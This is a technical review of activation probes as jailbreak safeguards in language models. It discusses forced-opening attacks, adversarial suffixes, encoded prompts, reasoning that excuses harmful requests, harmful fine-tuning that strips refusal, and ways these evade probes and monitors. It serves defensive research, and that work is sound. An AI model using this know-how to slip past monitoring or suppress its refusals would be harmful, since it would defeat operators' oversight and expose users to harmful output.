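At each layer, a model computes the activation at position t from the previous layer's activations at positions 1 to t. Before the first layer, the activation depends only on the token at that position, so at every layer an activation depends only on the tokens up to its own position. If the prompt has n tokens and the forced opening starts at position n + 1, the opening doesn't change the activations at positions 1 to n. In the earlier notation, δ = 0 at every prompt position, so a probe there gives the same score.

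This holds only if the probe reads a position before the opening. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Alex Kwon measured the component along a harm probe's direction at the start of the reply in Qwen2.5-1.5B. It was 2.80 normally and 0.22 with an agreeable opening. It fell to −0.82 when the forced opening introduced a fun fact, so the value seems to depend mostly on which words are there. Software that takes the last token of the model's input would put the probe at the end of the opening and lose most of the signal.

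In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, Mitra (2026) reported that defences based on prompt activations fail against forced openings. In November 2026, Mitra added a note that the experimental results were unsupported because of errors in the evaluation code.

### Harm scores on the requests the model answers

Kwon trained a probe on activations at the last prompt token, using harmful requests from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. The probe gives a score from 0 to 1. Kwon then forced the model's replies to harmful requests to begin with a short agreeable phrase.

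| Model | Refusals without the opening | Refusals with it | Mean harm score of answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% | 0.981 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.958 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 100% | 0% | 0.907 |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 100% | 15% | 0.96 |

Harmless requests averaged between 0.04 and 0.12 in the four smaller models. The attack worked less well on Qwen2.5-7B, which still refused 24% of the harmful requests. Kwon checked 48 replies from Qwen2.5-1.5B that contained no refusal phrase and found harmful content in 45 of them.

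Because of the token order, the opening can't lower these scores, but whether they were high to begin with had to be measured. Kwon also reports that the probe caught all the attacked requests with no false positives, and points out that this is just its ordinary accuracy on AdvBench and Alpaca.

The SmolLM2 result is the most informative about what the probe measures. SmolLM2 answered 37% of the harmful requests even without the forced opening. If the probe had tracked only refusal, it would have scored those requests like harmless ones, and its AUROC would have been about 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.5 = 0.82. Its actual AUROC was 0.99, so the probe picked up something other than refusal, although this could include differences in style between AdvBench and Alpaca.

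A forced opening also changes how the failures overlap. Suppose a probe misses 10 of 100 harmful requests. If the opening makes the model answer all 100, the probe's miss rate on answered requests is 10%, the same as its overall rate. The two protections don't fail together by the definition used here, but the model now answers all 10 requests the probe misses.

With a weaker opening, refusals can again correlate with the harm score. Kwon tried a milder phrase on 70 harmful requests, and Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 and answered 29. The harm score predicted which requests it refused with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer. In the example above, a weaker opening might get 40 requests answered, including 6 of the 10 that the probe misses. The probe's miss rate on answered requests would then rise to 15%, even though fewer requests would get past both protections.

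### Where in the reply does refusal fail?

To find where the opening takes effect, Kwon added the harmfulness direction back to Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations at different positions in the reply. The 22 positions tested were the four tokens of the forced opening and the first 18 tokens the model generated.

| Where the direction was added | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3% |
| All 22 positions | 41% |
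| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Start of the reply only | 9% |

"First half" here means the opening and about seven more tokens. The direction has to be added to the opening, because adding it only to tokens the model had generated restored at most 3% of refusals.

As a control, a related test at the same layer used random directions of the same length. These restored 14% of refusals on average, compared with 48% for the harmfulness direction. Replacing the whole activation at the start of the reply with an average from harmful prompts restored every refusal, but so did an average from harmless prompts, so this effect can't be attributed to harmfulness. Any large disruption at that point seems to stop the model from continuing in line with the opening.

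Kwon had more success with the average difference between the model's activations when it refuses and when it continues from the opening. Adding this difference over the first half restored 74% of refusals on new prompts and raised refusals of harmless requests only from 12% to 18%. A random vector of the same length restored no refusals.

The opening might suppress a safety mechanism, or the model might just continue the text it has been given. Kwon tested this by preventing the early reply tokens from attending to the opening. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, whereas in a control that removed the same amount of attention to other tokens, the refusal rate was 1%. In the version of Qwen2.5-1.5B without safety training, blocking attention to the opening reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. Most of the effect therefore seems to be ordinary text continuation,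 which can keep a model writing a harmful answer while its representation of the request stays intact.

### The probe still has to recognise the request

A forced opening can't make a prompt probe worse, but the probe may already be inaccurate. Kwon's probe gave an average score of 0.97 to harmful requests from AdvBench, but only 0.49 to harmful requests from XSTest, which are phrased differently. Adding a second source of harmful training prompts raised the XSTest average to 0.89, but it also raised the false positive rate on harmless requests that sound dangerous from 12% to 64%.

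The guarantee also doesn't cover attacks that rewrite the prompt. *Before the Last Token* (2026) reports that probes at the final prompt token caught most plain harmful requests but missed many of the same requests inside jailbreak templates. An attacker could use the forced opening to prevent a refusal and rewrite the prompt only to fool the probe. That might be easier than finding one prompt that does both.

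### When the model talks itself out of refusing

A reasoning model's chain of thought can have an effect similar to a forced opening. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that models trained further on maths or code sometimes justify a harmful request with an innocent reason the user never gave, such as testing a shop's security. This reasoning also comes after the prompt, so it doesn't change the prompt's activations.

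A probe that reads activations during a model's reasoning may miss harm that the model can recognise, if the reasoning excuses the request. Yong and Bach measured s1.1-7B's activations along one direction for compliance and another for perceived harmfulness. Sentences that excused the request raised compliance by 3.1 on their scale and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. When they made the model rewrite those sentences without the excuse, both changes were close to zero. Yet the reasoning models they tested still labelled 95% to 99% of the harmful prompts unsafe when asked directly.

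Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found a different pattern when they trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it throughout the reasoning of several models. In poorly aligned models, the probe's refusal score rose, levelled off, and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Disabling a small set of attention heads that lowered the score brought the attack success rate below 10%.

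Yin, Leong and colleagues interpret the high plateau as the model recognizing harm before its intention to refuse is suppressed. Their probe can't establish this because its refusal examples came from AdvBench and its other examples came from ordinary conversations, so the two sets again differ in both harmfulness and refusal. The experiment with the attention heads is better evidence that something late in the reasoning prevents refusals.

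Other researchers place the loss much earlier. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary chat models from the same families. The refusal signal was similar in both while they processed the prompt, but in the reasoning models it dropped at the first generated token. Forcing a single safety-related word at that position cut the attack success rate from 37% to 4% in the 8B model and from 49% to 20% in the 7B model.

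Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* that a probe on the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. These results may still be compatible with a sudden loss of refusal at the end. Two of the four models were Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, and Yin, Leong and colleagues saw little or no late drop in the Qwen3 thinking and Phi models they examined. An early probe could also predict which prompts a model will answer even if the refusal score drops late on all of them.

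Predicting refusal early is of limited use as a safeguard, though, because even a perfect predictor would flag only requests the model would refuse anyway.

### When the harm appears only in the reply

A probe that reads only the prompt gives the same score whatever the model replies, so it can't distinguish a harmful answer from a harmless one to the same question. This matters most when the prompt looks innocent. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compared harmful requests that were stated explicitly with ones that the model had to piece together from different parts of the prompt. When the prompts had no filler text, the models responded safely to all of the explicit requests but to only 52% to 60% of the scattered ones. The experiment didn't involve probes, but if a model works out what the user wants only while reasoning, the prompt's activations may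 contain little for a probe to detect.

Probes on the reply can use information that appears after the prompt. *ForeSight* (2026) labels each training example by whether the finished reply is harmful, and predicts that label from the activations after the first generated token. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes one score for the prompt's intent and another for the reply's safety, which is updated at every token. Waiting for more text can improve a probe's predictions. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025), a probe's F1 score rose from 50 out of 100 before the model began reasoning to between 75 and 80 after it finished.

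*HARC* also measures harmfulness in replies, on the hypothesis that a model may still recognise harm in its reply after a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a similar idea without an activation probe. At random points in a reply, they measured how likely a fine-tuned copy of the model was to continue with a statement that the content was illegal and unethical. When they stopped the replies where this was likely, the average share of jailbreaks blocked in Qwen2.5-7B rose from 31% to 95% across seven attacks. The check worked best immediately after the harmful passage and much less well later.

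The choice of token matters in the reply as well. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that the last generated token worked poorly for probing, so they inserted a copy of the formatting tokens that normally open the model's turn and probed those instead. Because the copy comes after the reply so far, its activations can reflect both the request and the answer. Linear probes on these tokens separated harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy and caught nearly all forced openings of up to 2,500 tokens. The team took those openings from a model they had trained to give harmful answers, so they were probably easier to recognise than a subtle or evasive reply.

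Probes on the reply add little delay. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), they took under a millisecond, while generation typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds. False alarms are a harder problem, because every check is another chance to stop a harmless reply. If a probe checks a 3,000-token reply every 100 tokens, and each check has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%. Real checks on the same reply are correlated, which would lower this figure.

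*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes that rely on the highest-scoring token often flag harmless text because of a single alarming word. Its method requires several segments to support a harmful verdict. Cunningham and colleagues average their probe's scores over a window of consecutive tokens for the same reason. Both methods need more text before they can flag a reply, and a service that streams replies will already have shown that text to the user.

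## Do probes catch jailbreak prompts at a usable false-alarm rate?

A linear probe misses most published jailbreaks when it is allowed to flag only 1% of harmless prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested one on twelve families of attack, including adversarial suffixes, persuasion and translation into Zulu. They ran it on four open chat models alongside three other detectors that use a model's internal state. HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal, MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmful and harmless examples, and GradSafe uses gradients.

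They trained the probe on 800 harmful and 800 harmless prompts, none from the twelve families. They set each threshold using about 1,000 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot traffic, and measured false alarms on another 500. The table gives the share of attack prompts flagged, with each family weighted equally.

| Model | Probe's mean AUROC | Probe, 1% budget | Probe, 5% budget | HiddenDetect, 1% budget | HiddenDetect, 5% budget |
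|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.950 | 36.3% | 70.5% | 7.9% | 48.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% | 1.2% | 8.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.881 | 28.6% | 50.6% | 0.8% | 9.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.889 | 18.8% | 40.3% | 26.8% | 52.9% |

The 41.6% on Llama-3 was the best result among the four internal detectors at the 1% false-alarm limit. It slightly understates how many jailbreaks the probe can catch at that limit, because the probe flagged only 2 of the 500 harmless prompts when 5 were allowed.

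Thresholds set on tidier data make a probe look much better. When Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold for 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, the Llama-3 probe caught 88.0% of the attacks. But it flagged 12.4% of the harmless prompts from ToxicChat and 17.4% of those from WildChat.

### A suffix attack that the probe almost never caught

Despite the averages, the probe failed almost completely on SAA ("simple adaptive attacks"), which puts a request into a template and appends an adversarial suffix. At the 1% budget, the probe caught none of the SAA prompts on any model. The table shows the results at 5%, alongside those of a simple check of the text's perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability, as it does for strings of unrelated tokens.

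| Model | Probe's AUROC on SAA | Caught by the probe | Caught by the perplexity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.882 | 0.2% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.586 | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.968 | 46.6% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.885 | 0% | 25.2% |

On Llama-3, the probe ranked SAA prompts only slightly better than chance. On Llama-2 and Vicuna, it ranked them fairly well but still missed them, probably because the 500 SAA prompts all make the same request and differ mainly in their suffixes, so their scores bunch together. As in the first section's example, the whole group can then fall below the threshold despite a high AUROC. A slightly lower threshold may catch the whole group. On Llama-2, for example, MTK's detection of SAA prompts rose from 11% to 100% as its false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

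One request repeated 500 times is a narrow test, so Tehabsim and colleagues also built SAA prompts from 850 different requests. On Llama-3, MTK detected 96.9% of these requests without the suffix but only 0.7% with it, so the suffix prevented detection. On Vicuna, MTK detected only 6.7% even without the suffix.

The perplexity check complements the probe because it catches different prompts. On Llama-3 at the 1% budget, the probe caught no SAA prompts and the check caught all of them. Flagging every prompt that either method flags would raise average detection from 41.6% to roughly 50% or more, and would flag at most 1.4% of the harmless prompts. The check does little against fluent text. A similar filter in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment blocked all 100 prompts with an adversarial suffix but none of 100 fluent jailbreaks.

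### Refusal signals compared with harm labels

*HiddenDetect* (2025) introduced a refusal-based detector for models that process images and text. It converts the activation at the last token into scores for vocabulary words and measures how closely those scores match a "refusal vector". This detector should do badly on jailbreaks that suppress signs of refusal.

On Llama-3 and Mistral, HiddenDetect, which relies on a refusal signal, caught less than 10% of the attacks at the 5% false-alarm budget. The probe, which was trained on harm labels, caught 68% on Llama-3 and 51% on Mistral. For SAA on Llama-3, HiddenDetect's AUROC was 0.09, meaning that an SAA prompt showed a weaker refusal signal than a harmless prompt in about 91% of pairs.

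The comparison is weaker evidence than it appears from those numbers. HiddenDetect beat the probe on Vicuna. Tehabsim and colleagues also had to adapt HiddenDetect to text-only models, so a poor choice of layers could explain part of its low scores, and they warn that their results don't rank the detectors. Training on harm labels seems to help on average, but on Llama-3 the probe still missed SAA, the attack that most affected the refusal signal.

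### The table that a direct test would fill in

None of these detection rates measures joint failure, because they cover every attack prompt, whether or not the model answered it. A direct test has to record both outcomes for each harmful prompt and sort the prompts into four groups:

| | Probe flags | Probe misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | a | b |
| Model answers | c | d |

Both protections fail on d requests, which the model answers and the probe misses. They tend to fail together if the probe's miss rate on answered requests, d/(c + d), is higher than its miss rate on all requests, (b + d)/(a + b + c + d).

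Tehabsim and colleagues report only the share of prompts flagged, (a + c)/(a + b + c + d), which doesn't determine d. The Latent Guard result is also incomplete because it covers only answered prompts, and Yin and colleagues' detector scores only put a limit on d.

It is hard to label which jailbreaks produced harmful replies. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 replies that a standard automated judge had marked harmful and found that only 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm, so they didn't interpret their detection rates as harm prevented. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks in low-resource languages, those with little training text, succeeded 96.0% of the time according to keyword matching but 2.7% according to a stricter evaluator. Zulu was one of the attack families that Tehabsim and colleagues' detectors missed most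 often. If Zulu prompts rarely produce a useful answer, missing them matters less than the average detection rates imply.

### Three experiments that fill it in

Few studies report enough to fill in the table. In October 2026, *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* still described Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment as the closest earlier measurement of correlated failure in a stack of defences. Karne's results give approximate counts for Gemma. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives counts for Llama-3.1-8B, but its detector uses attention weights instead of the residual stream.

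Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 800 attack prompts through unprotected Vicuna, and 588 worked. Their middle-layer probe blocked 30 of the 800 prompts and left every other reply unchanged, which reduced the number of successful attacks to 569. The probe therefore stopped 19 attacks that would have worked, and the other 11 prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

| | Gemma-4-31B (Karne) | Llama-3.1-8B (Luo) | Vicuna-7B (Alotaibi and Ahmed) |
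|---|---|---|---|
| Not answered, flagged | 206 | 31 | 11 |
| Not answered, missed | 101 | 42 | 201 |
| Answered, flagged | 71 | 4 | 19 |
| Answered, missed | 269 | 23 | 569 |
| Miss rate on all prompts | 57% | 65% | 96% |
| Miss rate on answered prompts | 79% | 85% | 97% |

In Gemma and Llama-3.1, the probe missed a clearly larger share of the prompts that the model answered than of those it refused. In Vicuna, it missed nearly all the prompts, whether or not the model answered. The Vicuna probe and the model's refusals therefore barely "fail together" by the definition used here, but this is still the worst of the three results for an operator, because the attack text hid harmful requests from a probe that catches most of them when they are written plainly.

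The Vicuna prompts came from eight separate searches, seven of which had adapted to some safeguard. The eighth is the fairest test because it tried only to make the unprotected model comply. Of its 100 prompts, 76 worked, and the probe stopped only one of those 76, so an attacker would have defeated the probe without knowing it existed. This is a single run on one weakly aligned model, but it matches what people who worry about shared failures predict.

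Alotaibi and Ahmed's Llama-2 results show a much bigger gap between the two miss rates. The probe missed 36% of all 800 prompts, but at least 93% of the prompts that worked. The 93% figure comes from the correlation between outcomes with and without the probe, which was 0.965. Because a probe can only turn successes into failures, the square of that correlation is a lower limit on the share of successful attacks that survive. One of the eight searches looked specifically for prompts that would evade the probe, which raises the 93% figure.

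### When a harm score is lower for the attacks that work

Luo and colleagues tested whether a harm score can also be used to predict which jailbreaks will succeed. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and made a second version of each by adding one of five short wrappers, such as a role-play or a claim of authorisation. The harmless requests got the same wrappers, so a detector couldn't succeed just by recognising a wrapper.

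The detector inserts three learned vectors near the start of a prompt and measures how strongly 20 attention heads weight those positions when processing the last token. Decision trees trained on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts then convert these measurements into a harm score. The jailbreak wrappers raised the number of harmful requests that Llama-3.1 answered from 5 to 27, and lowered the AUROC of the harm score from 0.936 to 0.803.

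Among the 100 wrapped harmful requests, the score's AUROC for predicting success was 0.220, so successful attacks usually scored lower than failed ones. A score that measured only harmfulness should have an AUROC near 0.5 here, assuming the answered requests were about as harmful as the others. The text classifier Llama Guard got 0.507.

Luo and colleagues found that higher scores still went with fewer successes after they controlled for the score of each request without its wrapper. This suggests that the pattern doesn't arise just because models answer the milder requests, which deserve lower scores. Their unusual detector doesn't seem to be responsible either, since attention weights measured without inserting anything gave 0.149 and a text-only adaptation of HiddenDetect gave 0.248.

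At a threshold that flagged 5.7% of harmless prompts, the score caught 42.5% of the failed attacks and 14.8% of the successful ones. Raising the false-alarm rate to 11.1% increased these shares to 80.8% and 29.6%. So the detector mainly caught attacks that Llama-3.1 would have refused anyway. It still did better than blocking prompts at random, which would have stopped only 5.7% of the successful attacks at the lower false-alarm rate.

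Luo and colleagues also estimated why the score missed successful attacks at the stricter threshold. They attributed about 53% of the misses to requests that the score would have missed even without a wrapper, 23% to wrappers lowering scores generally, and 24% to successful attacks tending to score lower than failed ones. This last factor, the link between probe and refusal, therefore caused fewer misses than the score's ordinary insensitivity, but at the higher false-alarm rate it accounted for 53%.

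The main weakness is that only 27 attacks worked on Llama-3.1, and a second automated judge accepted just 14 of those, though the AUROC stayed at 0.220. With seven stronger attacks, including PAIR and AutoDAN, 325 of 354 successful prompts scored below the 5% threshold. The pattern did not hold for Mistral, which answered 70 of the wrapped requests. Its own score had an AUROC of 0.470 for success, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

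### Training a probe to predict success

If harm scores are low on the attacks that work, an operator could instead train a probe to predict whether an attack will succeed. Luo and colleagues tried this with the same internal measurements and got an AUROC of 0.930. It fell to 0.875 when they tested on a wrapper left out of training. On WildJailbreak, a more varied collection, it was 0.725, compared with 0.651 for a classifier that used only word frequencies.

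The drop is larger when the attacks differ more. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 300 harmful requests and 35 methods. For five models, it trained probes on the activation at the last prompt token to predict whether each attempt would work. When the training and test sets contained the same methods, accuracy was above 80% on three models and at least 70% on the other two.

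They then repeated the training with one method left out each time. Linear probes' average accuracy on the unseen methods ranged from 41% in Qwen-2.5-7B to 79% in Ministral-8B, and on many of these methods the probes did worse than guessing. In an earlier version of the paper, Kirch, Field and Casper used test sets with equal numbers of successes and failures, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. A linear probe on Gemma-7B fell from 93% accuracy to an average of 64% on unseen methods.

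Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt, though they acknowledge that there might be a universal feature their probes couldn't find. Non-linear probes didn't transfer reliably either, so a more flexible probe isn't an easy fix.

A second problem with using a success probe as a safeguard is that every example in this training set was a harmful request, so the probe never had to distinguish a successful jailbreak from a harmless prompt that the model answers. Its false-alarm rate would be meaningful only if an operator combined it with a harm detector or added harmless prompts to the training set.

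### Do the probes detect harm at all?

A simpler explanation for poor transfer is that probes may learn the surface form of their training prompts, which was the concern behind the earlier objection about style. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers on last-token activations from seven models and reported at least 98% accuracy on prompts from the same datasets. But when tested on a new dataset, AdvBench, a Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions, with Alpaca as the harmless examples, caught only 15.2% of the harmful requests.

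The choice of datasets probably exaggerates this collapse. The harmful training examples were questions, whereas AdvBench, like Alpaca, consists mostly of commands. A classifier that had learned to treat questions as harmful and commands as harmless would fail in this way. That supports the complaint about surface patterns, but it also means a better mix of training prompts might fix much of the problem.

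In their next experiment, Wang, Wei and colleagues kept the form of harmful prompts constant and had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words with innocent ones, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca still flagged 79% of the harmless versions, but only 4% after GPT-4o reworded them. Some replacements may have left a hint of the original meaning, because GPT-4o was told to choose similar-sounding words, but that seems unlikely to explain most of the 79%.

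They also found that a word-counting classifier was correct on 84% to 100% of prompts from familiar datasets. This is weaker evidence because it shows only that the datasets are easy to separate by vocabulary, and a probe could get the same score by recognising harm instead.

The models did much better than the probes when asked directly whether a request was harmful. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 99.8% of the AdvBench requests harmful and every Alpaca and Dolly prompt harmless. The model can therefore recognise harm, and the probe fails either because of what it learned from its examples or because too little of the model's judgment has formed at the one position the probe uses. Asking the question also leads the model to compute an answer that it may not compute when it only reads a request.

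Encoded prompts are the clearest case of a detector responding to how a prompt is written rather than whether it is harmful. When Luo and colleagues encoded only the harmful prompts, using Base64 and two letter-substitution ciphers, their score separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89. When they encoded both groups, the AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, close to chance. Zhang and colleagues' high detection rate on Base64 jailbreaks could also come from detecting the encoding.

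Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether MTK detects a missed attack better when given examples of it. They replaced 200 of its 800 stored harmful examples with prompts in the SAA format. On Llama-3, this raised detection of SAA at the 5% budget from 0.2% to 100%, while replacing the same examples with ordinary harmful prompts left it at 0.2%. The SAA prompts also lowered average detection of the other eleven families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, they lowered detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

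## How does retraining the model change the link between probe and refusal?

Fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing while its activations still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A probe fitted before fine-tuning may still fail, because fine-tuning changes the activations but not the probe's weights or threshold. Another kind of training strengthens refusal by making it depend on the model's representation of harm, which could make the probe and refusal more likely to fail on the same prompts.

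### Training a model against a probe

*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* (ICML 2026) used a probe's score as a training signal. It started with models that answered harmful requests, either because their refusal direction had been ablated or because they had never had a refusal mechanism. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses the same design and gives detailed results for Mistral 7B and for Llama 3 8B with its refusals ablated.

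The probes gave each token of the model's replies a score z and classified the token as harmful if z was above 0. The training loss for a token was max(0, 1 + z), so a token that scored 1 added 2 to the loss, and a token that scored −1 or less added nothing. A second loss term kept the model's answers to ordinary instructions close to the original model's.

The studies compared three kinds of probe. A frozen probe kept its original weights. A continuously updated probe was fitted to the model's new activations after every training step, starting from its previous weights. A reinitialised probe was fitted from scratch each time. The table shows the results for a single linear probe. Harmfulness is an automated judge's average score, from 0 to 1, for replies to 40 harmful requests. The AUROC is for a new probe fitted after training.

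| Probe used in training | Harmfulness, Mistral | Harmfulness, Llama | New probe's AUROC, Mistral | New probe's AUROC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Reinitialised | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

With the frozen probe, the loss fell to zero but the models kept giving harmful answers. Training had lowered the scores of both harmful and harmless replies. Suppose harmful replies score 2 on average, harmless ones score −2, and the threshold is 0. If training lowers every score by 3, the averages become −1 and −5. The probe now misses the typical harmful reply, although the gap between the averages is still 4 and the AUROC hasn't changed.

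In that example, moving the threshold to −3 would fix the probe, but real changes can be more complicated. The weights of the updated and reinitialised probes turned by up to about 90° during training, which is a good reason to refit the weights as well as the threshold. It doesn't prove that the original weights had become useless, since two very different directions can separate the same groups in a space with thousands of dimensions.

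The models trained with updated probes rarely refused outright. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, Llama took "bomb" to mean a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other replies were broken text, especially from Mistral. Counting every non-refusal as an answer would therefore greatly overstate the number of joint failures for these models. A new probe also gave its highest scores to the word "bomb" in one of the harmless recipes, which could cause a false alarm.

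This protection depends little on the usual refusal direction. Ablating refusal directions again raised harmfulness by at most 0.07 in the models trained with continuously updated probes, but raised it from 0.09 to 0.76 in the ordinary Llama 3 8B. However, further fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations raised one probe-trained model's harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.83, while the ordinary model's harmfulness barely changed.

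### Do ordinary updates break a probe?

The frozen probe faced an unusually hard test because the training directly rewarded lower scores. But Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found similar shifts when training didn't involve a probe. They fine-tuned six open models on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. After 100 examples, the models' refusal rates on harmful requests fell from at least 91% to at most 6%.

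They then applied linear probes fitted before the fine-tuning. Their AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995 across 72 tests, but in 49 of those tests the old threshold classified no more than 60% of prompts correctly. The threshold tended to be less accurate the further the scores had moved.

An update like this can make the model and the probe fail together without any jailbreak. The model answers plainly worded harmful requests, and if their scores have fallen below the threshold, the probe misses them too. This matters for companies that let customers fine-tune a model and then host the fine-tuned version. Scores can also rise, causing the probe to flag harmless prompts.

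Lee and colleagues reset the threshold using only harmless prompts, which are easy to collect. Accuracy then ranged from 45% to 97% on sets of 200 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Flagging every prompt as harmful would have scored 67%, so a new threshold was not enough in the worst cases.

Their results also suggest why the harm signal remains after retraining removes refusal. Probes on three base models, which had no safety training, reached AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the safety-trained versions. Most of the separation therefore comes from pretraining, so undoing the safety training needn't remove it. Some of it probably comes from vocabulary, since a classifier that only counted words scored about 0.84.

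Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness representation barely changed when they trained models to accept harmful instructions. However, *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning turned harmfulness-related directions by an average of 54.4°. The average was 20.4° with a defence that preserved much of the models' tendency to refuse. If a harmfulness direction turns by an angle θ and the difference between the group averages keeps its length, a probe along the old direction retains cos θ of the original gap, which is 58% at 54.4° and 94% at 20.4°. Training that damages refusal may therefore tend to damage an old probe too, but these averages don't show how often both happen.

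*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested frozen probes in 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and update. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely so that it needs fewer resources to run, was largely harmless. Fine-tuning often made the probes worse, and probes for private information were the most fragile kind, seven times as fragile as the sturdiest.

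A check after a model update needs to include the probe's threshold. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as stale if its AUROC falls by at least five points. That criterion would miss a uniform shift in scores, because such a shift leaves the AUROC unchanged even though it can make the old threshold useless.

Refitting a probe doesn't always require new labels. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* used the same 1,500 labelled replies for the first fit and every later one. The model only has to process them again to produce new activations. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) also recovered high detection accuracy by retraining their probes after using them to train a model. An operator would still have to measure the new probe's false-positive rate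 on ordinary traffic.

### Tying refusal to harm recognition

The training method in *HARC*, short for "Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling", aims to make any request that the model represents as harmful trigger a refusal. Its loss uses a prompt's harm reading, p_harm, and refusal reading, p_ref, which are the activations' cosines with the two directions at the same two token positions as before. On a harmful prompt, the loss is

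max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref).

This is zero only when both readings are at least 0.5. On a harmless prompt, the loss is

max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref),

which is zero when neither reading is positive. For example, a harmful prompt with a harm reading of 0.6 and a refusal reading of 0.1, the pattern seen in DAN prompts, has a loss of 0 + 0.4. Training then raises its refusal reading. Nothing in the formula compares the two readings with each other. They become linked because training raises both on harmful prompts and lowers both on harmless ones.

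The same kind of loss, with its own pair of directions, applies to the start of the reply. It covers up to four layers at a time (25 to 28 in Llama-3.1-8B and 21 to 24 in Qwen-2.5-7B). The method recalculates the directions every 200 training steps, for the same reason a probe needs refitting. Two further loss terms train the model to refuse harmful prompts and to keep its output on harmless prompts close to the original model's.

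The table compares each model before and after training. The first two rows show average ratings by an automated judge, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The last row shows the average score on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming, following instructions and conversation.

| Measure | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness under four attacks | 0.430 | 0.092 | 0.632 | 0.133 |
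| Harmfulness under CodeAttack | 0.350 | 0.290 | 0.417 | 0.340 |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 10.9% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Harmless requests refused, CoCoNot | 7.4% | 8.1% | 9.4% | 4.2% |
| Capability | 0.668 | 0.670 | 0.714 | 0.717 |

*HARC* calls the first row the attack success rate and reports that it fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama and 4.75 in Qwen. These figures are average ratings, so the number of successful attacks may not have fallen by the same factors.

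Coupling accounts for only part of the improvement. On three of the attacks, training with only the written refusals and the term that preserves ordinary output achieved about 70% of the total reduction in harmfulness in Llama and half of it in Qwen. Adding coupling produced the rest without making the models much more cautious. A standard method that trains on pairs of safe and unsafe replies reduced Llama's harmfulness further, to 0.067, but made it refuse 49% of the harmless XSTest requests.

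The results are slightly more mixed for larger models. In Qwen-2.5-72B, harmfulness fell from 0.523 to 0.148, but refusals of harmless CoCoNot requests rose from 2.7% to 14.8%. Anyone who can retrain the model can also easily remove the protection. In Llama-3.1-8B, retraining on about 160 harmful examples undid it.

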